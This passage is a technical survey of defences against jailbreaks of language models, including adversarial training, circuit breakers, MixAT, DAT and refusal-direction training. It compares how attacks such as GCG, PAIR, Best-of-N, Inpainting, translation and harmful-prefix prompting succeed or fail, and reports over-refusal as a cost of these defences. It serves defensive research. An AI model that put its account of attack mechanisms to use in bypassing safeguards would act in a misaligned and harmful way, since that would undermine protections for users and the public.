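The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h_s is (3, 4), moving h′_s to (4, 3) lowers the cosine only to 0.96, but moving it to (4, −3) lowers it to 0. Because of the maximum in the formula, training does not push the cosine below 0. During training, c_s falls from a constant α to α/2, while c_r rises from 0 to α/2. Zou, Phan and colleagues applied the rerouting at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100.

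The main difficulty is getting an aligned model to produce the internal states that lead to harm, because a plain harmful request produces those that lead to refusal. The training data therefore included harmful replies with the requests removed. On Llama-3-8B, adding these replies cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

By design, the method covers harmful text similar to its training examples, whatever prompt led to it. Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that the vectors behind a harmful output do not depend on the attack that elicited it. If that were true, one set of harmful texts would be enough to protect against every attack. But a model's internal states might well differ when it writes the same content in another language or inside a story. Coverage also depends on the subject. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong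 within that category, and training on broad categories carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

In the first results, the rate of harmful replies fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B, averaged over ten tests, one of which involved no attack. Some of the attacks may not have been strictly held out, although the paper calls them unseen, because the researchers chose their settings using stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Stronger attacks later succeeded much more often.

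Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that the loss moves harmful vectors away from where they used to be without keeping them apart from harmless ones. They replace it with a *triplet loss*, which compares distances. For harmful text, it is

$$\max\big(0,\;d(h'_s,\bar h')-d(h'_s,h_s)+m\big)$$

where d is a distance, h̄′ is the average of the new harmful vectors and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once each new vector is closer to that average than to its old position by at least m. A matching term keeps harmless vectors near their old positions and away from the harmful average. Simko and colleagues also bring back an attacker, a small network that they insert at a random layer and retrain as the model changes.

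### MixAT: perturbing a persuasive prompt

CAT searches close to a plain request, where there are few real attacks. Dékány and colleagues search around an attack prompt instead. Their method, MixAT, rewrites the request with one of the 40 persuasion techniques from PAP, then perturbs the embeddings of the result. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of request x, the permitted set is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}=\{\,x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

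For each batch, MixAT perturbs rewritten requests with probability α and plain ones otherwise. In the pancake example, a rewrite might argue that cooking at home saves money. With the default α of 0.5, about half of the batches would perturb rewrites like this and the rest "Give me a pancake recipe". If α is too low, the model is weaker against persuasion, but if it is too high, the model trains on so few plain harmful requests that it can start to comply with them.

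DualAT, a simpler version of MixAT, alternates between training on unperturbed rewrites and on perturbed plain requests. Unlike MixAT, it never trains on perturbed rewrites, and it was generally less robust.

MixAT trains on persuasive rewrites and small perturbations around them. It doesn't train on other fluent attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, but these seem close enough to persuasion that it is reasonable to hope the defence extends to them. GCG's gibberish prompts are much less similar, so Dékány and colleagues tried making 10% of the training mix GCG prompts, each from a short search of 100 steps. This meant the model was trained against GCG too, but it raised the cost of training a 7B model from about $11 to $80. Generating all the attacks only once, on the original model, roughly doubled the share of requests that at least one test attack could break.

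### DAT: prompts written to fit a response

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail on simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense. They attribute this to training on too few kinds of prompt. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), produces more kinds with Inpainting, the attack in which a diffusion model fills in prompts to fit a harmful response.

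1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model writes 1,000 candidate prompts, or 100,000 in all.
2. The target model replies to every candidate, and the StrongREJECT judge scores the replies.
3. DAT keeps the 16 best prompts for each behaviour, which leaves 1,600, or 1.6% of the candidates.
4. Training goes through these prompts six times and perturbs their embeddings afresh each time.

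The objective combines the two kinds of variation:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_h,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y_h)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\ln p_w(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\ln p_w(y_s\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here w stands for the target model's weights and p_diff is the diffusion model. Hu and colleagues set no practical limit on the size of δ, so the number of gradient steps limits the search. With 20 steps per prompt on Llama-3-8B, six passes through the data take about 192,000 gradient steps. A single standard GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates, although those evaluations need only forward passes. Writing and judging the 100,000 candidates adds work, but developers need to do it only once.

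The filter matters, since training on the 16 worst candidates for each behaviour gave much less robustness. However, the paper describes the filter both as choosing prompts by the judge's score and as choosing those that make the harmful response most likely, and these two criteria may not select the same 16 prompts.

DAT trains on the kind of prompt that its diffusion model writes, so a test with Inpainting is not a held-out test. It covers past-tense requests and translations to the extent that the diffusion model produces them. As with CAT, protection against GCG and Best-of-N depends on whether training on perturbations carries over to text. Hu and colleagues prove that the training objective stays close to the ideal one if the diffusion model closely matches natural prompts, but they don't show how closely it matches them. Chen and colleagues group DAT with the methods that aim at one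 scripted reply, which is accurate for its perturbations but overlooks the variety of its prompts.

### Retain losses

Like R2D2, most of these methods add a *retain loss* on harmless text, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything or write nonsense. CAT uses ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a stored answer y to a harmless request x. Sheshadri and colleagues used that for Llama-2, but for Llama-3 they penalised the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original model:

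$$L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{v}p_0(v\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p(v\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over possible next tokens v, and training adds the results across the positions in the answer. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and the original model answers "Tea" with probability 0.7 and "Coffee" with 0.3. If the stored answer is "Coffee", fine-tuning gives a loss of 1.20 and pushes the model to change, even though nothing is wrong with it. The KL loss is zero because the model still matches the original. If safety training then lowers the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1 and gives the rest to "Sorry", the KL loss rises to 1.21.

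The KL loss therefore preserves what the model already does, which is useful when the model's own answers are better than the stored ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL loss generally gave better results, and DAT uses it too. Developers can also combine it with fine-tuning on the stored answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking information, gives fine-tuning a weight of 1 and the KL loss a weight of 0.5.

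CAPO has no separate retain loss, because its comparison with the frozen copy already discourages large changes. Circuit breakers preserve internal vectors instead of output probabilities. Most methods compute the retain loss without perturbation, but Chen and colleagues perturb the harmless requests too, so the model learns to answer them normally even when its internal state has shifted.

A retain loss protects only the behaviour its data represents, and common benchmarks can miss damage to the rest. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Many standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they leave out the markers that format a prompt as part of a conversation.

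Over-refusal remains common even with retain losses. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 98% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 48% after CAT and 40% after MixAT. Circuit breakers can't be compared fairly on this test because their retain data includes XSTest. Circuit breakers raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on ordinary user requests from 2.2% to 6.2%.

A retain loss that is too strong can also preserve the weakness that training was meant to remove. Dékány and colleagues trained the Zephyr-7B model with LAT using each kind of retain loss. With the KL loss, the model complied with 93% of XSTest's safe prompts, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. With the fine-tuning loss, attacks succeeded on only 52.5% of harmful requests, but the model complied with just 38% of the safe prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test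 of general knowledge, also fell from 56% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing. They had trouble finding settings between these extremes, so the results may reflect how hard LAT is to tune more than which loss is better.

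## Theory of when robustness should carry over

Training on perturbed vectors protects a model against some text attacks but not others, and a theory of transfer should predict which. Existing theories either analyse the training problem mathematically or propose a common weakness that different attacks exploit.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues, who developed DAT, start from the gap between the risk that developers want to reduce and the one they can measure. Let q be the distribution of prompts x and harmful replies y in natural language. The *population robust risk* is the average worst-case loss over q:

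$$R_{\text{pop}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Developers can train on only a finite set of prompts, and their search for δ is imperfect. *Optimisation error* arises when the search misses the worst perturbation near a training prompt, and *approximation error* arises when the training prompts do not cover the prompts that occur in language.

Suppose developers train a model to refuse perturbed versions of the request "Give me a pancake recipe". A stronger search for perturbations makes the model more robust around that sentence, but it may do nothing for "How did people make pancakes in the 1950s?", which is not a small perturbation of it. Hu and colleagues argue that most adversarial training reduces the optimisation error and neglects the approximation error, which would explain the failures on past-tense requests.

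Hu and colleagues divide adversarial prompts along similar lines. A *data-specific* prompt is one that could plausibly precede a harmful reply in ordinary text. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A *model-specific* prompt is unlikely to precede a harmful reply in ordinary text but exploits a quirk of one model, so it should rarely transfer. They class Inpainting's prompts as data-specific and those of GCG and Best-of-N as model-specific. When they took prompts found on Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, Inpainting's transferred far better.

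Best-of-N fits this scheme poorly because its random changes aren't tuned to any model. Its successful prompts usually fail when resent even to the same model, so they may transfer poorly mostly because they succeeded by chance. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that prompts transfer better when they work strongly on the first model and when the two models represent text similarly. The conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, covers 20 open models and 33 attacks. Training the first model on the second one's replies to harmless prompts also increased transfer. A prompt can therefore be specific to a group of similar models, so specificity is a matter of degree.

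The two errors seem to need different remedies. On Llama-3-8B, training on perturbations alone cut Best-of-N's success rate from 99% to zero, but cut Inpainting's only from 98% to 88%. Training on diffusion-written prompts without perturbations cut Inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N's only to 88%. PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 13% with either method and to 8% with both. The Inpainting result is the least informative because the diffusion-trained model was trained against that attack.

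### How much the DAT bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the approximation error. Let R_diff be the same risk as R_pop, but with prompts drawn from the diffusion model. The proof assumes that the loss always lies between −M and M. It also assumes that the diffusion model's prompts for a given harmful reply are close to the real ones, with an average *total variation distance* of at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. (The ε here has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation.) Then

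$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Moving a share ε of the probability from some prompts to others can change the average loss by at most ε times the loss's full range, 2M.

With M = 10 and ε = 0.2, the gap can be as large as 4. For example, 20% of real prompts might be in the past tense, and the diffusion model might never generate any of them. If the loss were 10 on those prompts and −10 on the ones it generated instead, the averages would differ by 0.2 × 20 = 4. A language model with a risk of 1 on the diffusion model's prompts might then have a risk of 5 on real ones. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, ε would have to be at most 0.005. The true ε could easily be much larger, because small mismatches at each token compound over a whole prompt.

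DAT also departs from the assumptions. Its loss is unbounded, although clipping could bound it. Its filter keeps only the most effective prompts, which no longer follow the diffusion model's distribution. Hu and colleagues support the theorem with the finding that raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. But drawing more prompts from the same diffusion model leaves ε unchanged, so the result supports only the weaker claim that variety helps.

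An even larger limitation is that R_pop weights each prompt by how common it is, whereas an attacker can choose a rare one. A prompt that makes up a millionth of natural language barely affects R_pop even if it works every time, so a perfect diffusion model would still not guarantee security.

WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, partly addresses this by minimising the loss under the worst reweighting of the training prompts within a fixed KL divergence of their original weights. A prompt's weight grows exponentially with its loss. For example, two prompts with losses of 0 and 2 get weights of 12% and 88%, instead of 50% each, when the parameter that controls the strength of this effect is 1. WARDEN can therefore emphasise a rare prompt in the training set, but it can't account for one outside the set, because any distribution that includes such a prompt has an infinite KL divergence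 from the training distribution.

More conventional guarantees don't establish when robustness should carry over either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's vulnerability, but the bound applies only if the attack stays within a fixed distance of the original input. The paper explicitly excludes jailbreaks and prompt injection.

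### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, address the narrower question of how long the suffixes used in training must be to protect against longer ones. Their proof concerns a *linear transformer*, a one-layer model with a simplified form of the attention step that language models use. Its prompt contains N numerical examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ. The model must infer the rule from the examples and predict y for a new x, which is a simple case of *in-context learning*.

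The attacker appends M more examples and shifts each x by up to a fixed distance, to make the prediction as wrong as possible. These examples play the part of suffix tokens. For a model trained against M_train of them and attacked with M_test, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

where d is the number of coordinates in each x.

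Suppose an attacker uses a suffix of 100 tokens. If training used suffixes of 20 tokens, the ratio in brackets is √100/20 = 0.5. If it used suffixes of 5 tokens, the ratio is 2. The last term of the bound scales with the fourth power of this ratio, so it is 256 times larger with the shorter training suffixes. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, developers need only double the length of the training suffixes to keep the ratio the same.

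The bound describes how error grows with length, but it leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't be used to predict a success rate. The proof assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the rest of the prompt and that training continues indefinitely. The attacker in the proof only tries to make the answer wrong, whereas a jailbreaker tries to get a particular kind of answer.

Fu, Ding and colleagues then trained five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG, with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced success rates by at least 30%, even against 120-token suffixes. This training took 13.8 hours on Vicuna-7B, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

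The pattern was less consistent for suffix attacks that the models had not been trained against. For the GCQ attack, the correlation was 0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B but zero on Llama-3-8B. Two other attacks almost always failed on the trained models, so there was little variation for the ratio to explain.

All of this concerns suffix length within one family of attack, and the theorem is no reason to expect protection against a different family. But training Vicuna on gibberish suffixes also made it refuse some fluent prompts, which the theorem doesn't explain. Training with five-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 53%, and longer suffixes made little further difference (the rate was 55% with 50 tokens). The success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, fell from 76% to 39% with five tokens and to zero with 20.

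*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis to CAT. Fu and Wang give the linear transformer an embedding matrix, perturb the embedded examples during training, and then attack the original inputs. Their bound on the error falls as the training perturbations get larger, which helps explain how training on vectors that match no text can protect against adversarial text. The bound also depends on how much the matrix stretches different directions. If it stretches one direction strongly, a modest change to the input could become a larger change to the embedding than the model saw in training. They added a penalty on uneven stretching to CAT and got a better balance of robustness and usefulness on real models. Their theorem still covers only suffix attacks.

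### A few shared framings

In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* listed as an open question whether robustness to one category of jailbreak improves robustness to others. Robustness should carry over if attacks that look different exploit the same weakness.

Markasserithodi and colleagues propose that the attacks share a small set of framings, such as fiction, an assigned persona, a hypothetical scenario or an academic purpose, which they call *latent attack primitives*. Because the CHASE attacker had no templates to copy, they argue that its reward led it to the framings that work, and that AutoDAN, PAP and TAP arrive at the same framings by other methods. A defender that learns to recognise harmful requests inside these framings should then resist all of these attacks. They cite a 2023 study of user-written jailbreaks, in which 98%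 of the prompts involved some kind of pretence.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would give broad robustness. To test it, they trained an otherwise identical defender on prompts from PAIR. That comparison changes the source of the prompts but doesn't hold their variety constant, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

### The first tokens of the reply

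Another explanation looks at what safety training changes in the model instead of what the prompts have in common. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply. They call this *shallow safety alignment*. The probability of a harmful reply h₁h₂… to a request x is

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1)$$

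Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. In the pancake example, the model might almost never begin with "Sure" but still write the whole recipe when it does.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that aligned and unaligned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma differed most in their predictions for the first few tokens of harmful replies. The unaligned version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the aligned version's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

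They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before changing to a refusal. After this training, the success rate of an attack that starts the model's reply with five harmful tokens fell to 2.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The success rate of an attack that varies the randomness settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The fine-tuning included no GCG prompts, so robustness did transfer to an attack the model wasn't trained on. But all three attacks depend on getting past the opening refusal, and the experiment didn't test persuasion or role-play.

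*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) goes further and attributes nearly all recent jailbreaks to this weakness. But the weakness may be avoidable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effects of training across the assessment. Overwriting the decision still changes how safe the reply is, so an attacker who can manipulate the assessment may succeed.

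### A direction for refusal

A third explanation is that the weakness lies in the model's internal vectors. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. Removing it from the vectors makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) computed this direction, r, by subtracting the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They measured how four kinds of attack (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks) shifted the vectors in three models. All four tended to shift them in the direction opposite to r, much more than would be expected by chance.

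Restoring the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests made nearly all the attacks fail. This is only limited evidence that the attacks worked by reducing that component. Adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might block an attack that had worked in some other way.

Their defence, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse even when r is removed from its vectors, without searching for attacks. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 63.5% to 16.6%, PAIR's from 69.7% to 21.8% and AutoDAN's from 77.4% to 28.5%. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on Llama-3-8B made the model answer in Italian or in informal English. Yu, Do and colleagues suggest that the prompts they used to compute r were too uniform to cover such cases.

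Later work found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which it treats as evidence that the directions are distinct. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compares the shifts that different jailbreaks cause and finds similarities mostly in the same range, but treats them as evidence of a common mechanism. It also finds that subtracting one jailbreak's shift makes other jailbreaks, including GCG, less successful.

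The two readings are compatible. A cosine of 0.5 is a strong relationship, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero. But if two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing the first from the second still leaves 87% of the second's length. If attacks overlap to this extent, a defence against one should give partial protection against the rest.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, present the strongest evidence against a common mechanism. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to predict which of 10,800 jailbreak attempts would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on five models when their training data included every type of attack. On a type they had not seen, they often did worse than guessing, except on one model with little safety training.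 But a probe can fail this way by learning superficial signs of each attack, so the result doesn't rule out a common mechanism.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different patterns of transfer.

| Explanation | Expected transfer | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared framings | Training on varied rewrites protects against other attacks that use stories, roles or authority, but much less against gibberish, scrambled letters or translation | Equally varied prompts without these framings protect just as well |
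| Shallow alignment | Training a model to recover from a harmful opening weakens every attack that relies on one, whatever its style | Such attacks work as well as before on a model that reliably recovers |
| Single refusal direction | Training without the direction weakens all attacks | Some attacks succeed while the direction keeps its usual value for harmful requests |

More than one of these explanations could be true, because they describe different stages of the same process. For example, a fictional framing might suppress the refusal direction, which would make an agreeable first token more likely.

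Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another that exploits the same weakness, because training may not repair that weakness. R2D2 became much more robust to GCG than to PAIR, even though Yu, Do and colleagues found that both attacks suppress the same direction. A model trained on GCG can lower its loss by learning to refuse gibberish, which helps little against a fluent prompt.

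## Experiments that train on one attack and test on others

The most direct way to test whether a defence works against other attacks is to train a model against one attack and then run others on it. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with R2D2, which trains a model against GCG. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, previously one of the models most resistant to GCG. They also ran more than a dozen other attacks on the trained model. Some robustness carried over to all of them, but the amount varied greatly.

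### R2D2 and fluent prompts

Zephyr-7B is the natural comparison for R2D2 because it comes from the same base model and much the same fine-tuning code but had no adversarial training. The table gives success rates over all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviours, so its GCG figure differs slightly from the headline figure. In the few-shot attack, an attacker model writes new prompts after seeing examples of prompts that came closest to working.

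| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| None (plain request) | about 65% | 14.2% |

GCG's success rate fell by 92% and TAP's by 9%. On self-contained requests alone, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

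Comparing R2D2 with Zephyr makes R2D2 look good, because Zephyr's developers tuned it to be helpful and did not train it to avoid harmful outputs. Zephyr therefore complied with most plain harmful requests. The comparison does not separate the effect of learning to refuse at all from the effect of learning to keep refusing under attack, and ordinary safety training might have produced much of the gain against handwritten jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP each succeeded only 9.3% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been through several rounds of manual red-teaming.

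The results also suggest that R2D2 learned from GCG to treat gibberish itself as a reason to refuse. It complied with 14.2% of plain requests, but with only 5.5% of requests carrying a gibberish suffix that GCG had optimised against it. For requests that come with a supporting document, the figures were 48% and 21%.

The model can't have learned only to resist garbled prompts, because AutoDAN and the handwritten jailbreaks are fluent and also lost most of their success. AutoDAN and GCG both try to make the same kind of agreeable opening likely, and R2D2 trains the model not to produce it. But the few-shot attack also picks its examples by the probability of a target text, and it lost less than a third of its success, so a shared objective is not enough to explain which attacks R2D2 stops.

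Defences designed to stop gibberish have a similar limitation. A perplexity filter rejects improbable text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the replies. It relies on the fact that a GCG suffix tends to stop working when a few of its characters change. PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so they should pass a perplexity filter as easily as AutoDAN's did. A story or a claim of authority should also survive a few typos better than a GCG suffix does.

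### Two sets of prompts in the same training pipeline

Markasserithodi and colleagues wrongly state that the evaluation of R2D2 covered only GCG. Their own experiment compares two sources of training prompts, which R2D2's did not. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through the CHASE pipeline with the same settings, one on rewrites from CHASE's learned attacker and the other on prompts from PAIR. They then ran five attacks on each copy, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and 100 from BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful prompts.

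The table shows the mean StrongREJECT score, where lower is safer. Each figure averages the results for the two sets of requests.

| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on learned rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 (−79%) | 0.508 (−24%) |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 (−11%) | 0.270 (−50%) |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 (−19%) | 0.216 (−62%) |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 (−4%) | 0.270 (−52%) |
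| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 (+56%) | 0.097 (+48%) |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 (−28.6%) | 0.272 (−43.2%) |

The means understate the difference because they include PAIR, the attack that one of the models had trained on. Without PAIR, the reductions are 9% and 51%.

The result for TAP is the most surprising. TAP is a branching version of PAIR, yet training on PAIR's prompts barely helped against it. Perhaps the model learned something particular to those prompts, such as the style of the attacker model that wrote them. A defence trained on one attack can therefore fail to carry over to another that searches in nearly the same way.

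Markasserithodi and colleagues say that only the source of the prompts varied, but they don't give the number of PAIR prompts or measure how varied either set was. Training on a small or repetitive set would generalise badly whatever its source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of training prompts matters a lot, but much weaker evidence for their theory of shared framings.

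It is also unclear whether the test requests were new. Markasserithodi and colleagues say in one place that the attacker's training requests came from BeaverTails alone, and in another that they came from BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The test used all 100 of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours, so if the second description is right, some of the test requests were also used in training, even though the attacks were held out.

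The defender trained on learned rewrites gained least against PAIR, and the gain did not come mainly from refusing more often. On the JailbreakBench requests, it refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training, and its score fell from 0.705 to 0.565 only because its replies became less convincing or specific. PAIR generates a new prompt in response to each refusal, so it can search for whatever the training missed. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replayed PAIR prompts that JailbreakBench had stored, none of them worked. The replay used a different judge, but on its own it would have suggested complete protection against PAIR. Stored GCG prompts also failed every time, though handwritten jailbreak templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

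Training on the learned rewrites made the model more vulnerable to translation attacks, which put the request into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. The model refused 92% of the translated JailbreakBench requests before training and 77% after, and the mean score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The mean is low because it includes refusals, which score 0. The other replies averaged about 0.5, although Markasserithodi and colleagues call the remaining harm negligible. The PAIR-trained model got worse by a similar amount, so the likely cause is the training procedure, which may have weakened refusals in languages it didn't cover.

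Two more cycles of attack and defence brought the mean score down to 0.162 and then 0.115, a total reduction of 76%. PAIR's score fell to about 0.25. By then the model refused nearly half of PAIR's prompts, but Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests these later versions refused.

### Persuasion, perturbations and both

In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues separated two kinds of training attack that other experiments combine. They trained models on PAP's persuasive rewrites alone, on embedding perturbations alone (CAT), or on both (MixAT). They then tested the models on PAIR and GCG, which were not used in training. The last column shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered.

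| Model | Training | PAIR success | GCG success | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| | Persuasion | 15.0% | 55.0% | 94.0% |
| | Perturbations | 55.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| | MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 67.5% | 47.5% | 98.0% |
| | Persuasion | 22.5% | 52.5% | 84.4% |
| | Perturbations | 70.0% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
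| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 82.5% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| | Persuasion | 50.0% | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| | Perturbations | 72.5% | 5.0% | 52.4% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 5.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 97.5% | 70.0% | 98.8% |
| | Persuasion | 92.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| | Perturbations | 65.0% | 12.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

The two kinds of training protect against different attacks. Training on perturbations cut GCG's success rate sharply on all four models, even though the perturbed vectors match no real text. It reduced PAIR's success rate much less, and not at all on Llama-3. Training on persuasion helped against PAIR on three of the models, but it made almost no difference to GCG except on Zephyr. This is roughly what one would expect if defences transfer better to attacks that resemble those used in training, since GCG and the perturbations both use gradients to push the model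 towards a scripted reply, and PAP and PAIR both use arguments and stories.

But similarity doesn't explain why the combination works so well. On the largest Qwen model, PAIR still succeeded on most requests after either kind of training alone, but on only 2.5% after MixAT. After DualAT, which alternates between the two kinds of training but never perturbs a rewrite, PAIR succeeded on 15% of requests on Zephyr and 25% on Llama-3. So the perturbations seem to help most when they are applied to a prompt that is already an attack. Adding a small share of GCG prompts to the training mix reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% on the three models where Dékány and colleagues tried it.

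The results on the large Qwen model also show why a single failure to transfer shouldn't be given too much weight. After persuasion training, AutoDAN's success rate on this model rose from 17.5% to 55%. But the training worked poorly even against persuasion, which still succeeded on 35% of requests, down from 60%. Dékány and colleagues had made most of their design choices on Zephyr, where the same method worked, so the settings may have been wrong for a larger model.

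Each of these rates comes from 40 requests, and some are very noisy. When Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against one CAT-trained Zephyr model, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. A 20-point difference between partly robust models is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust. The results for strongly robust models were steadier. Three runs of PAIR against MixAT on Zephyr gave success rates of 0% to 2.5%, and a test with 240 requests gave 4.5%.

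The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of attack. When Dékány and colleagues tested R2D2 on HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded on only 7.5% and TAP on 15%, far below the 48% and 61% that Mazeika and colleagues had found. Different attack settings might explain that gap, but they cannot explain why PAIR succeeded on 87.5% and TAP on 62.5% of harmful requests from XSTest, all of which failed without an attack. These results fit R2D2's tendency to refuse requests because of their phrasing. It refused 70% of 40 harmless prompts that imitate HarmBench's phrasing. Testing on HarmBench alone would have suggested that R2D2's robustness transferred to PAIR, when it mostly did not.

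### Adding an attack that earlier tests left out

MixAT looks close to a solution in its developers' own tests. When they trained Llama-3-8B with GCG prompts included, at least one of their attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests. Hu and colleagues, who developed DAT, tested the same released model on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours with a different set of attacks, including Best-of-N and Inpainting.

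| Defence on Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

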